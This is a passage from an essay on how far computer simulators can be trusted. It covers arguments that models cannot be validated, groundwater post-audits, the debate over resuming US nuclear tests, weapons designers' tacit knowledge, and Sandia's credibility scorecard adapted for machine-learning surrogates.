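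Modellers fill these gaps with further assumptions, such as that the minerals in the rock have reached chemical equilibrium with the water, so the speed of the reactions can be ignored. When a prediction fails, they know something is wrong but often can't tell which assumption to blame. Oreskes and colleagues think a successful prediction leaves modellers in a worse position, because different models can produce the same output. For example, some geologists once explained the fossils of related animals in Africa and South America by continental drift and others by a land bridge, and the fossils fitted both ideas equally well.

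A match with the data can't show that a model is true. If a writer says she will stay home when it rains, a friend who finds her at home can't conclude that it is raining, because she may have stayed in to work on a sunny day. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues allow that matches can confirm a model by making it more probable, especially if they are many and varied, but hold that this confirmation is always partial.

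Oreskes and colleagues accept that this logic applies to every scientific hypothesis. Taken alone, it therefore counts equally against a 10,000-year forecast for a repository and a model of a beam that engineers have loaded a thousand times. Yet people reasonably rely on bridges designed with such beam models. The two cases differ in how many rival models still fit the data and in how far apart those models' predictions are.

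### Two errors that hide each other

Oreskes and colleagues also warn that errors in two assumptions may cancel each other out, and that the modeller often has no way to find out. A hypothetical aquifer, a layer of rock that carries water, illustrates this.

Rain soaks into the uphill end of the aquifer, and the water drains through the rock to a river. Let $R$ be the rate at which water enters and $P$ the rate at which wells at the uphill end pump it out. Let $C$ be the flow through the rock for each metre that the uphill water level stands above the river. Once the levels have settled, the water that enters must also leave, so the uphill level is

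$$h = \frac{R-P}{C}$$

metres above the river. Suppose that $R$ is really 20 and $C$ is really 1, but the modeller believes that $R$ is 40 and $C$ is 2. Both values are wrong by a factor of two. Before anyone pumps, the real level is $20/1 = 20$ metres and the model's is $40/2 = 20$ metres. The two also agree at every point between the hill and the river. In a wet year that adds 10% to $R$, both rise to 22 metres. The modeller can calibrate the model on ten years of water levels, test it on the next ten, and find no fault in it.

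Then farmers start to pump.

| Pumping rate $P$ | Real water level (metres) | Model's water level (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 |

Extra readings from the years before pumping, however many, would not have exposed the error, but a different kind of measurement, the flow into the river, would have exposed it at once, because the flow was 20 and the model put it at 40. This is why Oreskes and colleagues want modellers to test a model in many different conditions, including some that look irrelevant to its purpose. Analysts working on repository safety had argued that such tests waste resources and can lead people to reject models that are good enough for the job. Oreskes and colleagues grant that this sometimes happens.

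### What hydrologists found when they went back

Two groundwater specialists, Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), had made a similar case two years before the *Science* paper. In *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, they treated a model as a scientific hypothesis, which people can test and refute but never prove. They used case histories from South Dakota, New Mexico and California to show that calibration does not produce a unique answer. They wanted their field to drop "validation" and "verification" in favour of plainer terms such as "history matching". In a follow-up, *Ground-water models*, Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993) argued that the word "valid" gives the public an impression of correctness that few modellers would claim for their own work.

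In *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993), the head of the US Geological Survey's groundwater office asked staff to adopt the terms the sceptics had recommended, but added that changing the words does not change how much confidence a model deserves.

The hydrologists' evidence is more persuasive than their choice of words. Unlike the weapons laboratories, they can wait ten or twenty years and compare a forecast with what happened, which they call a post-audit. Oreskes and colleagues cite a 1992 review of five post-audits, in which no model had accurately predicted the future. In several cases, the modellers had calibrated on a record too short to cover the range of natural conditions.

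USGS describes the same problem in a model of Nebraska's Blue River Basin. Modellers calibrated it when farmers were pumping relatively little groundwater, and by 1965 the water level had fallen significantly only in the north of the basin. The model appears to have underestimated how much pumping would later reduce streamflow. According to USGS, post-audits often find that processes that hardly matter under light pumping become important under heavy pumping. The invented aquifer fails in a similar way, since $C$ has no separate effect on the water level without pumping.

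Some groundwater forecasts are wrong only because the modeller misjudged how much water people would use, which isn't really a flaw in the model. But Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, concluded from one post-audit that wrong pumping figures probably did not explain the whole error. He suspected that some of it came from treating a three-dimensional problem as two-dimensional, or from ignoring the sinking of the land.

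Other errors are more fundamental and lie in what hydrologists call the conceptual model, the basic picture of which rock layers exist, where the water comes from and which processes matter. Modellers have to settle on it before they can write any equations. *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota* reports one such error. In the original model, 98 to 99% of the water pumped from the aquifer had leaked in from another aquifer above it. The post-audit put leakage at 33%, with another 35 to 53% flowing in sideways through the aquifer itself and the rest coming from storage or from the bedrock.

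Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, estimated that 20 to 30% of model analyses meet a "surprise", which he defined as new data that make the prevailing conceptual model invalid. He described the data behind these figures as limited. Voss, in *The future of hydrogeology* (2005), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, summarised the result as roughly 25% and noted that modellers rarely use new data to check a finished model. Nobody therefore knows whether the checked models are typical. The figure is a rough guide to groundwater modelling around 2005, and it would be a mistake to apply it to weapons or ice sheets. But a forecaster who ignores a one-in-four chance that the conceptual model is wrong will state far too narrow a range.

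Good calibration does not protect against this. *From Models to Performance Assessment* (Bredehoeft, 2003) points out that modellers can often calibrate a wrong conceptual model adequately. *Revisiting "An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction" after 30 years* (2019) re-examines a 1988 exercise in which graduate students modelled an aquifer with many known properties, then forecast the water levels in its wells after a change to a river. How well a student's model matched the calibration data was unrelated to how well it forecast.

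One such surprise involved the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository that holds waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements, 655 metres down in the salt beds of New Mexico. If somebody accidentally drills into it, radioactive material could escape through the Culebra, a water-bearing layer of rock above the salt. *Ranking Competing geologic interpretations via foundation-model-assisted generative hydrologic inversion* (2026) recounts how the accepted view of this layer changed. The model behind the 1996 licence application treated the Culebra as sealed off from the surface. In that model, its water levels had been falling slowly since a wet period ended about 14,000 years ago, and would look steady while the plant was in use. Hydrologists later found that the levels were rising and responded to heavy rainstorms. In the revised picture, the layers above the Culebra do not seal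 it at a place called Nash Draw, so rain raises the water level there and the change spreads east towards the site.

The original picture of the groundwater lasted less than thirty years, though the forecast was meant to cover 10,000. The National Academies had observed that new test wells at such sites frequently bring surprises, which experienced hydrogeologists expect. A wrong picture does not by itself mean that the repository will break its release limits, because the error may not matter for the quantity that the rule covers. The sceptics' opponents build their case on this distinction.

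### Good enough for what?

The French hydrogeologist Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues replied to Konikow and Bredehoeft in 1992. Andréassian (2023) looks back on the exchange in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*. De Marsily's group said that groundwater models rest on two principles that nobody seriously doubts, conservation of mass and Darcy's law. Under Darcy's law, which holds in nearly every application, flow through rock is proportional to the slope of the water level. The layout and properties of the rock remain uncertain, they argued, but testing a model against data not used to build it raises confidence in both. Konikow and Bredehoeft agreed that post-audits were useful but still rejected the word "valid".

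This reply rules out some rival models but does not show which one is right. The wrong model of the invented aquifer conserves mass and obeys Darcy's law, and it would also have passed the test on unseen data. A harder test would be more likely to catch such errors. In 1986 the hydrologist Vít Klemeš proposed calibrating models on dry years and testing them on wet ones, or the reverse. According to Andréassian, Klemeš said many years later that he had always expected modellers to avoid his tests, because they knew their models would fail.

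Engineers and many ecologists dispute the sceptics' definition. To them, validation is a matter of degree, and a model passes if it is accurate enough for a stated use. This standard does not require the model to be true, so the sceptics' argument about proof does not apply. Validation in this sense can still be difficult. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, wrote that people can verify programs with a high degree of confidence, but called the validation of models the major bottleneck.

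The philosopher Wendy Parker has developed this view most carefully. Elisabeth Lloyd, also a philosopher, had argued that climate models gain support each time their output fits the observations. Parker replied in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009) that a fit can support only the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose, not the model itself. She extended the idea in *Model Evaluation* (2020), which starts from the 1994 paper. Climate scientists already work partly this way. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they gave less weight to some models from a recent international collection, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

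The invented aquifer shows how much this helps. Suppose a planner only wants to know whether the water will stay at least 5 metres above the river if farmers pump at a rate of 10. Every model with $R = 20C$ fits the old water levels, and for all of these models

$$h = \frac{20C-10}{C} = 20 - \frac{10}{C}$$

If $C$ is 1 the level is 10 metres, and if $C$ is 2 it is 15, so both models lead the planner to the same decision. But a model with $C$ at 0.5 fits the old data equally well and puts the level at zero, so the planner needs another fact to rule it out. If rainfall records show that $R$ cannot be below 15, then $C$ is at least 0.75 and the level is at least 6.7 metres, and the planner can approve the pumping without knowing which model is true.

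### What the objection still rules out

The planner's conclusion holds only if the true system is one of the models under consideration. If much of the water leaks in from another aquifer, as the modellers at Sundre believed, the formula is wrong and the limit on $R$ no longer guarantees anything. Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing*, recommend developing several rival conceptual models of a site side by side and discarding any that new data refute. This makes surprises less likely, partly because a team that has relied on a single model is slow to give it up. But they acknowledge that several authors have concluded that nobody can list every plausible model in practice.

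When a model is meant to predict something that nobody can observe, nobody can directly check whether it is adequate for that purpose, so people have to argue for its adequacy from other evidence. They also have to state the purpose. Only 33 of the 59 studies that Enemark and colleagues reviewed did so in their introduction, though many of the rest were mainly developing new methods.

Someone must decide how accurate a model needs to be. Analysts at Sandia had proposed that a repository model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this assumes the regulations are adequate. They also quoted the hydrologist C. F. Tsang, who noted that a standard may require more accuracy than the data can ever support, in which case people have to replace it with a more plausible one. This is sometimes reasonable, but it also lets a project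 relax the standard until its model passes.

The sceptics are right that modellers should not call a simulator "validated" without naming a use and a range of conditions, and that even a close fit to the available data is not enough to justify trusting it outside the range of those data. But their argument does not show that it is wrong to act on an unvalidated model. If the margin is wide enough that every credible rival model leads to the same decision, it doesn't matter much which one is true. People can still disagree about whether the list of rivals is good enough, and logic cannot settle that.

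### When nobody wrote the assumptions down

Oreskes and colleagues mention artificial intelligence only in passing, saying that the same limits no doubt apply to many of its models. In one respect, the limits apply more strictly to these models. Suppose someone trains a neural network on the invented aquifer, using rainfall, pumping and water levels from the years before anyone pumped. It will learn that more rain means higher water and do well on later years without pumping. But pumping is zero in every training example, so nothing in the training determines how the network responds to it. It might even predict that water levels will rise when farmers start pumping. The modeller with the wrong $R$ and $C$ at least gets the direction right, because conservation of mass is part of the formula.

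De Marsily's reply therefore supports hybrid simulators but not those that have learned only from data. One such hybrid is the ice-sheet model of He and colleagues, in which a conventional solver still enforces conservation of mass.

When a learned simulator fails, the cause is also harder to find. At the New Mexico repository, hydrologists could identify and replace the assumption that had failed, which was that a seal lay above the Culebra. A neural network has no explicitly stated assumption like this to replace. Parker (2024), in a handbook chapter also called *Model Evaluation*, lists opacity and scarce observations of the real system among the obstacles to judging a model.

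A learned simulator's developers can still write down some of its assumptions, including which data they used, which inputs they left out and what structure they imposed. But its users may not know enough about the data to judge those assumptions. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor test when one group produces the data and another uses them. Learned simulators are likely to have the same problem, because they often train on data that somebody else collected for a different reason.

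Written assumptions are less of a safeguard than they seem, however. The Sundre and Culebra models were based on explicit descriptions of the ground that were wrong. Where outcomes are available to check a model's predictions, there is also a respectable case for ignoring its assumptions if the predictions are good. Andréassian draws on the statistician Galit Shmueli, who treats explanatory and predictive power as separate qualities, and on the ecologist Hal Caswell, who argued that a model can succeed as a predictor and fail as a theory. By this standard a learned simulator that forecasts well needs no further defence. But there are no outcomes to check for a banned test or a 10,000-year repository, so the sceptics' objection is stronger against a learned simulator, whose users have neither a forecasting record nor a list of physical assumptions to argue from.

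## The testers' case: confidence comes from tests and the people who ran them

Weapons laboratories have no new explosions to check their simulators against because governments decided to stop testing. Nobody can check a forecast of a glacier in 2100 ahead of time, but a government that doubts its weapons simulators could resume explosive tests, and some American politicians want to. Social scientists who studied the laboratories in the 1980s and 1990s argued that weapons designers had learned much of what they knew by running tests and had never written it down, so it would be lost when they retired.

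### "Sometimes you've got to test it"

Eardley and colleagues, the JASON panel that reviewed QMU, recalled three camps from the years after the last test. One thought that research could never make up for the lost tests and that testing had to resume. Another thought the country needed neither research nor tests, because it could rebuild each weapon exactly as it was first made. The third, small at first, expected research without tests to eventually produce real confidence. This third view prevailed, helped by much faster computers and the promise of new experimental facilities. The rebuilding camp went quiet because the country could not remake the weapons to their original specifications, partly for environmental reasons.

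The first camp still has supporters. In October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the test-ban treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority. Many opponents argued that stockpile stewardship was too new for anyone to know whether it could replace tests, and that other countries might cheat with explosions too small to detect. In 2024 Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in President Trump's first term, argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should test new nuclear weapons in the real world instead of relying on computer models alone.

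On 29 October 2025 President Trump seemed to adopt the idea. He wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had instructed the Department of War (his administration's name for the Defense Department) to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025), a podcast on arms control, played the explanations that followed. Vice President Vance said the country sometimes has to test its arsenal "to make sure that it's functioning and working properly". He added that the government knew the weapons worked and wanted to keep on top of it. Defense Secretary Hegseth argued that a country is less likely to end up in a nuclear war if it understands its weapons and checks that they work.

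Neither man mentioned simulators, but the intuition behind their remarks is sensible. If an engine had not been started since 1992, most people would want to start it before relying on it, however good their computer model of it was.

### How much a few more tests would tell

As the JASON panel had warned, even renewed testing would not produce firm statistics. One reason is that the laboratories never ran a long series of identical tests. When a test gave an odd result, they could not easily tell whether it was due to chance or to some definite cause.

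The car engine shows how many tests the statistics would need. Suppose one type of engine fails to start one time in 100, and another type fails one time in 50. The chances that each starts 20 times in a row are

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

so 20 clean starts hardly help a tester to tell which type is on the bench. To rule out a failure rate of one in 100 at the customary 95% level, the tester needs 299 starts without a failure. The United States averaged about 22 nuclear tests a year between 1945 and 1992, and spread them over many designs and purposes.

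The testers have a better argument. Suppose every engine has a gasket made of a new material, and the engineers see a 10% chance that the material won't hold. As in the 2009 committee's Scenario B, either all the engines have the problem or none do, so starting one engine shows which is true. A full test also exercises the gates that nobody thought to list, which a simulator cannot do because it can only show failures that follow from the equations or data its makers gave it.

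So the value of one more test depends on how likely it is that every copy of a weapon shares an unnoticed fault. The people responsible for the existing weapons consider this too unlikely to justify a test. In *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy* (2026), the transcript of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in May, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that, to assure reliability, "there is not a need for explosive testing". Senator Jack Reed said that the heads of NNSA and the laboratories had reached the same conclusion for 25 years in a row.

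It isn't obvious which conclusion the laboratory directors' interests favour. A critic could object that they are vouching for their own programme, but a return to testing would also bring the laboratories money and interesting work.

The case for testing is stronger for new designs, which were O'Brien's subject, because the old tests support a design less the further it departs from the ones in the archive. Wright told the senators that the country had stopped designing weapons after the Cold War and "lost our mojo a bit", and that it now needed to build some new capabilities.

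### The tests that never stopped

The treaty bars its signatories from exploding nuclear devices for any military or civilian purpose, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), an October speech, the association's director Daryl Kimball says that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction and to allow any test that doesn't.

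This still allows a lot of testing. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, told the senators that his agency runs more than 1,000 tests a year on the stockpile, covering all kinds of components. Scientists also run "subcritical" experiments in Nevada, which stop short of a chain reaction. At Livermore, the National Ignition Facility uses lasers to produce small fusion reactions, and Reed said it simulates the conditions of an underground test in a way no other country can match.

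Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada went further at the same hearing, saying that, according to experts, projects under construction at the old test site would yield far better data than another explosion could. This is plausible for the things those projects measure, since scientists can repeat a partial experiment and measure it more closely than they did most of the old underground tests. Rosen also complained that the 2027 budget request left out the construction money, and she attributed the omission to a technical error.

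However, each partial test checks only one part of the simulator, and only the simulator predicts how the parts act on one another. A mechanic could likewise bench-test the plugs, fuel pump and gearbox every day for thirty years without ever running the engine. Better partial tests therefore make the simulator more trustworthy, but they don't reduce anyone's dependence on it.

Some of the activity in Nevada is unrelated to the reliability of American weapons. The chemical explosion that NNSA (2026) announced on 30 September, for example, was meant to help detect other countries' tests.

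### From the President's post to December 2026

Officials began to reinterpret the President's instruction within days. It was puzzling because the Energy Department, not the Defense Department, is responsible for nuclear explosive tests. The post may have been a response to Russia, which had just announced tests of two new delivery systems, a missile and a torpedo. Ernest Moniz, a former Energy Secretary, read it that way in his *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz on President Trump's Remarks*, because he believed neither Russia nor China had carried out an explosive test since the 1990s. Stein, one of the podcast's two hosts, doubted that even the administration knew what the President meant.

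Wright's interpretation on 2 November was that the planned tests would cover "all the other parts of a nuclear weapon", and he added, "These are not nuclear explosions" (Losey 2025, in *Experts*). When the interviewer asked whether people in the Nevada desert should expect a mushroom cloud, he told them not to worry. The President had been coy about whether he had ordered explosive tests, according to Fortune (2025). Later that month, sources told CNN that Wright, Williams and laboratory officials planned to go to the White House to talk the President out of explosive testing.

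The Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* reported that Williams said at his confirmation hearing in April 2025 that he would not recommend testing, though he called the decision "above [his] pay grade". At the hearing in May 2026, Rosen asked Wright to promise that the administration would not carry out an explosive test. Wright declined, saying that the decision belonged to the President, who might have "other reasons" for a test besides reliability. Williams said the question had a geopolitical and a political side.

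Neither official argued that computer models had failed or that the laboratories needed a full test to check them, so both had conceded the point that matters most for simulators. Their remaining argument was about sending a message to rivals, and evidence about simulators has little bearing on it.

The argument about rivals sharpened in 2026, when the United States accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported in August that both China and Russia deny testing. Kimball told diplomats in October that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations and the seismic data on the 2020 event were inconclusive. Inspectors could have visited the site at short notice if the test ban treaty were in force, but nine states, including the United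 States, still have to ratify it.

Opponents of testing put most weight on how other countries would respond. Experts who spoke to Losey expected them to follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. Kimball predicted a "chain reaction" of tests and called a resumption a strategic disaster. The United States carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions, so it has more old data to check its simulators against than any other country. Its rivals would probably learn more from a new round of tests than it would. This argument is least persuasive to people who want to test because other countries do, and most persuasive to people focused on national advantage. It does not depend on the simulators being right, so even someone who distrusts them can conclude that the data from another test would not be worth the consequences.

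The moratorium has held so far. In October 2026 the administration was pressing for American and Chinese officials to visit each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). By early December nobody had reported an American nuclear explosion, and the President had not publicly withdrawn his instruction.

### What the designers never wrote down

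The second view concerns people more than data. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, separated knowledge that people can put into words, equations or diagrams from "tacit" knowledge, which exists only in the people who have it. Their example is riding a bicycle. Most people can do it but hardly anyone can explain how, and children don't learn it from a list of instructions.

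The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his Edinburgh colleague Graham Spinardi drew on the history of nuclear programmes and on interviews with designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. They summarised this work in a newspaper article that summer, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In 1945 a spy gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of an American bomb, and they set out to copy it. The Soviet team included some of Europe's best physicists and had top priority from Stalin, but it took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. British scientists, several of whom had worked on the American bomb, took longer still and ended up with a significantly different design.

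The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were emphatic that the laboratories' computer programs, some a million lines long, did not remove the need for human judgement. The two researchers wrote in 1995 that no more than a few dozen fully experienced American designers remained, and that the number was falling fast. A designer who was 30 at the time of the last American test is now 64.

The copying stories don't isolate the effect of skill, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Making a first bomb is also a different task from judging whether an old one still works. And designers have an interest in saying that their judgement can't be replaced. But the interviews are consistent with the findings of QMU's reviewers, who concluded years later that the estimates of uncertainty depended heavily on experts.

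The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson did fieldwork at Livermore in the late 1980s, while the laboratory was still testing. He argued in *Nuclear Rites* (1996) that the tests also served as a kind of initiation. Young scientists became full members of the community of weapons scientists by taking part in them, and a successful test gave everyone a sense of mastery over the weapons.

If Gusterson is right, a test can raise people's confidence by more than its value as evidence. The JASON panel similarly distinguished reliability, which scientists may be able to calculate, from confidence, which the President needs from the laboratories. Veterans who miss the tests may miss both the evidence and the confidence, and it is hard to tell from their testimony how much they miss each.

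Someone can accept all this and still oppose new tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi favoured disarmament, and welcomed the idea that nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented" if designers left no successors. Preserving the skill would also take more than an occasional test. On their account, people acquire it through face-to-face teaching or long trial and error, so one explosion ordered for diplomatic reasons would teach few designers much.

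The laboratories have other ways to pass on some of the testers' experience. The JASON panel wanted them to collect every failed or surprising test (about one in fifty, by its informal estimate) in a searchable database and train new designers on it. The database would preserve what people recorded at the time, but not a veteran's sense that a result looked wrong before anyone knew why. New designers also get practice from current work. Wright said that NNSA was running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once, which must offer more trial and error than the years with less warhead work did, though without full tests.

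Some designers who spoke to the JASON panel mourned the decline of expert judgement that they expected QMU to bring, while others thought QMU could not work without such judgement. Some younger designers worried that they would spend their careers looking for impossibly precise answers to badly posed questions.

Unwritten knowledge is missing from a learned simulator's training data. The simulator can learn from the recorded result of an old test, but not from a designer's reasons for distrusting that result. Those reasons are available only if someone has asked the designer and written down the answer, and the time left to ask is running out.

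### AI on the way to a real test

Where testing is allowed, AI can also help engineers get to a test sooner. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle that its laboratories designed with the help of AI and two supercomputers and made with 3D printing. Scientists had dropped it twice in May from 32,000 feet over a proving ground in Utah. The agency called both flights successful and said it would use the data to improve later vehicles.

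NNSA said the work was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing. It did not explain the comparison in its announcement, and 3D printing may account for much of the saving. But the testers would approve of the order of events. Computers generated a design and the vehicle flew within months, so measurements could soon reveal any error in the prediction.

Aires Tide is therefore poor evidence about whether AI can be trusted where no test is possible. The two successful drops show that the vehicle worked on those two occasions. To judge the tools, an outsider would need to see how closely the predicted flights matched the measured ones, and NNSA's announcement did not include that comparison.

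## The case for holding learned simulators to the older rules

The Aires Tide team had real flights to compare with its predictions. Where no one can take such measurements, Jakeman and colleagues would trust a learned simulator only after the same verification, validation and uncertainty quantification required of a physics-based one. Engineers have spent decades learning how computer predictions go wrong, and most of those lessons still apply when a network replaces the equations.

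Jakeman and colleagues offer 16 recommendations as a guide to open modelling, not as a rigid checklist. The recommendations fall into four groups: defining the problem, verification, validation, and keeping a model credible over time.

Defining the problem is the same job for a network as for a program, but the checks that come afterwards are harder to carry over. Before training anything, the modeller writes down what people already know about the system, what the model is for, which quantities it has to predict and under what conditions. Oreskes and the other sceptics complained that modellers called their work valid without naming a use. A modeller who follows these recommendations has to name one.

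### Verification without a known rate

A physics-based program's error should shrink at a known rate as its grid gets finer, and checking that it does is the strictest way to verify the program. Jakeman and colleagues point out that most neural networks have no such rate, so they can't be verified this way.

Suppose an engineer trains a network on 1,000 examples, then on 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, and finds errors of 2.0%, 1.4%, 1.3% and 0.9% on fresh examples. The error fell by 0.6, 0.1 and then 0.4 percentage points. These drops follow no pattern, so the engineer can't say how much error would remain with unlimited data, or whether the small drop in the middle came from a bug.

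A theorem guarantees that a large enough network can match any continuous function as closely as desired. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024), a Sandia presentation, describes this as a necessary condition but in practice not a sufficient one. Suitable weights exist, but training may settle on worse ones.

Some of the older checks still work for learned simulators. For example, the modeller can choose an answer in advance, such as the string that sags by $\sin x$, train a network on the problem that has that answer, and see whether the network recovers it. A failure shows that something is wrong, but the modeller then has to work out whether the cause is the code, the data, the size of the network or the training.

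Engineers can also check a surrogate in a way they can't check a physics-based program, by running the parent program once on any input and comparing the answers. As with the engine starts, if the surrogate stays within tolerance of the parent at 299 fresh random inputs, an engineer can be 95% confident that it strays on no more than 1% of inputs drawn in the same way. That 1% could still lie right at a cliff, where the spark stops igniting the fuel, so it would be sensible to run the parent more often there. Comparison with a parent isn't possible for a network that learned directly from measurements, because it has none.

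### What training adds to the list of errors

Measurements usually set a few coefficients in a physics-based simulator, but data determine nearly all of a learned simulator's behaviour, so mistakes in the data become mistakes in the model. Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* gives this as the reason to establish the data's credibility first. A surrogate's data come from runs of its parent simulator. If the parent used too coarse a grid, the surrogate learns the grid error along with the physics, and correcting it requires generating new examples and retraining.

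The weapons programme has paid for work on this problem. Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) describes a project on signals from non-destructive tests of stockpile parts. The team wanted to find out which features of the signals carry useful information, how noisy they are, and how much of the resulting uncertainty is aleatory. More data or a better model can reduce only the rest, so a laboratory can use the split to see where spending could help.

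Hybrids bring further errors. Acquesta used epidemics as her example. A conventional epidemic model divides the population into groups, such as people who can catch the disease and people who have it, and written equations move people between the groups. The equations leave things out, so researchers add a network that learns the missing part from data:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = f(u) + N(u)$$

Here $u$ holds the size of each group, $f$ is the written part and $N$ is the network's correction. The correction can bring the model closer to the recorded cases, but the modeller then has to account for uncertainty in the coefficients of $f$, the weights and structure of $N$, the numerical solution, and whatever both parts still miss. If $N$ learned its correction during a quarantine, it may keep applying that correction after the quarantine ends.

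Training is also a source of error. It usually starts from random weights and stops short of the best possible fit, so two networks with the same structure and the same data give slightly different answers. A modeller can measure this variation by training several networks. Suppose five networks predict a drag of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 units on a wing, and the parent program gives 100. If a wind tunnel measures 110, all five are wrong by 8 to 12 units, and the spread among them does not reveal that error.

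### Sandia's scorecard

Somebody has to record whether the modellers did all this checking. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) gives the full description of a scorecard that Sandia developed for physics-based simulations. It scores six elements from 0 to 3: geometry, physics, code verification, solution verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. At level 0 the modellers rely on their own judgement, and at level 3 independent reviewers have assessed essentially everything. One example in the report scores 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0, in that order, so its physics is decent but the modellers have checked neither its numerical errors nor its uncertainties.

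Oberkampf and colleagues were responding partly to two attitudes they had met. Some modellers assumed that the simulation with the most detailed physics must predict best, which Oberkampf and colleagues "flatly reject". Others trusted whatever a particular scientist produced. Oberkampf and colleagues valued such scientists highly but thought nobody could do a large analysis alone. This is a fair reply to testers who would rely mainly on veteran designers, though the veterans' knowledge is still needed.

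They also found that users kept taking a higher score to mean a more accurate prediction. A team that has ignored uncertainty might run its model several times and discover that variation in the strength of some welds has a large effect. Its last score would then rise from 0 to 1. The decision-maker would have learned how uncertain the predictions are, but the predictions would be no more accurate. If managers insist on a summary of the scores, Oberkampf and colleagues want it to include the minimum, the average and the maximum. For the example above these are 0, about 0.8 and 2. The average alone would hide the two elements that nobody had checked.

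Level 3, the top level, is hardest to reach in the cases that need it most. Oberkampf and colleagues intended it for cases such as certifying a system mainly by simulation rather than by tests of the complete system. But level 3 in validation requires experiments under conditions directly relevant to the application, on single effects and on several effects acting together. Nobody can run such an experiment on a glacier in the climate of 2100, so a forecaster could do everything else perfectly and still fall short on validation.

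The scores also depend on the people who give them. In *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues describe the scorecard as a tool for drawing out expert opinion.

### The same scorecard for machine learning

A network that has learned everything from data would score 0 for physics on the original scorecard, however well it predicted, because level 0 covers models whose form is unknown or entirely empirical. Sandia's researchers have therefore adapted the scorecard's elements.

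| Element in 2007 | Version for machine learning | What the developers have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry and representation | Data representation | Are the training and test data representative? |
| Physics and material models | Domain awareness | Which physical behaviour must the model preserve, and does it? |
| Code verification | Code correctness | Can they assure the quality of the software? |
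| Solution verification | Explainability | Can they explain the model's answers to its users? |
| Validation | Validation | Do the predictions agree with real data kept out of training? |
| Uncertainty quantification | Uncertainty quantification | Which sources of uncertainty can they reduce, and which can't they? |

Whether this adapts the standard or lowers it depends on the row. Domain awareness is a real test that requires no new measurements. If the network trained on the invented aquifer predicts that pumping raises the water level, anyone who enters a few pumping rates will see the mistake. But the test would not catch a network that gets the direction right and the amount badly wrong.

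Explainability is a poor substitute for solution verification because it doesn't give the modeller a numerical estimate of the error, in degrees or metres, as refining a grid does. According to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, participants in a project on AI in nuclear operations concluded that explainability alone is insufficient where the safety consequences are higher. Acquesta called this part of the scorecard one of the hardest to define, and said that developers need to assess how mature the explanation methods themselves are.

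She also distinguished a model's credibility, meaning the technical evidence for it, from trust, meaning the user's state of mind. Someone can trust a model that has no credibility, and a plausible explanation can easily raise trust more than credibility.

### A wing goes through the checks

Kirsch, Fathi and Rider (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction*, tried the adapted scorecard on a simple case, a network meant to predict the lift and drag of a well-known symmetrical wing section at different angles to the wind. They ran the parent, a conventional airflow program, on three grids, the finest with 3.84 million cells, to estimate its numerical error, and compared its results with wind-tunnel measurements. Then they trained the network on the program's results.

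Kirsch and colleagues tested the network by cross-validation, a standard method in machine learning. They divided the examples into ten groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, then repeated this until every group had served as the test. They did the whole procedure three times. The typical error in the lift and drag coefficients was around 0.0001.

When they compared the network with the wind tunnel instead, the error was moderate and followed almost the same pattern as the error of the program that generated its training data, so they concluded that most of it came from that program. Cross-validation could not have shown this, because every example in all ten groups came from the same program. Jakeman and colleagues therefore insist that cross-validation is not validation in the engineer's sense. The choice of groups can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If somebody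 holds out random weeks from a simulation of a glacier, the network has usually been trained on the weeks on either side, so it can easily fill in the gap.

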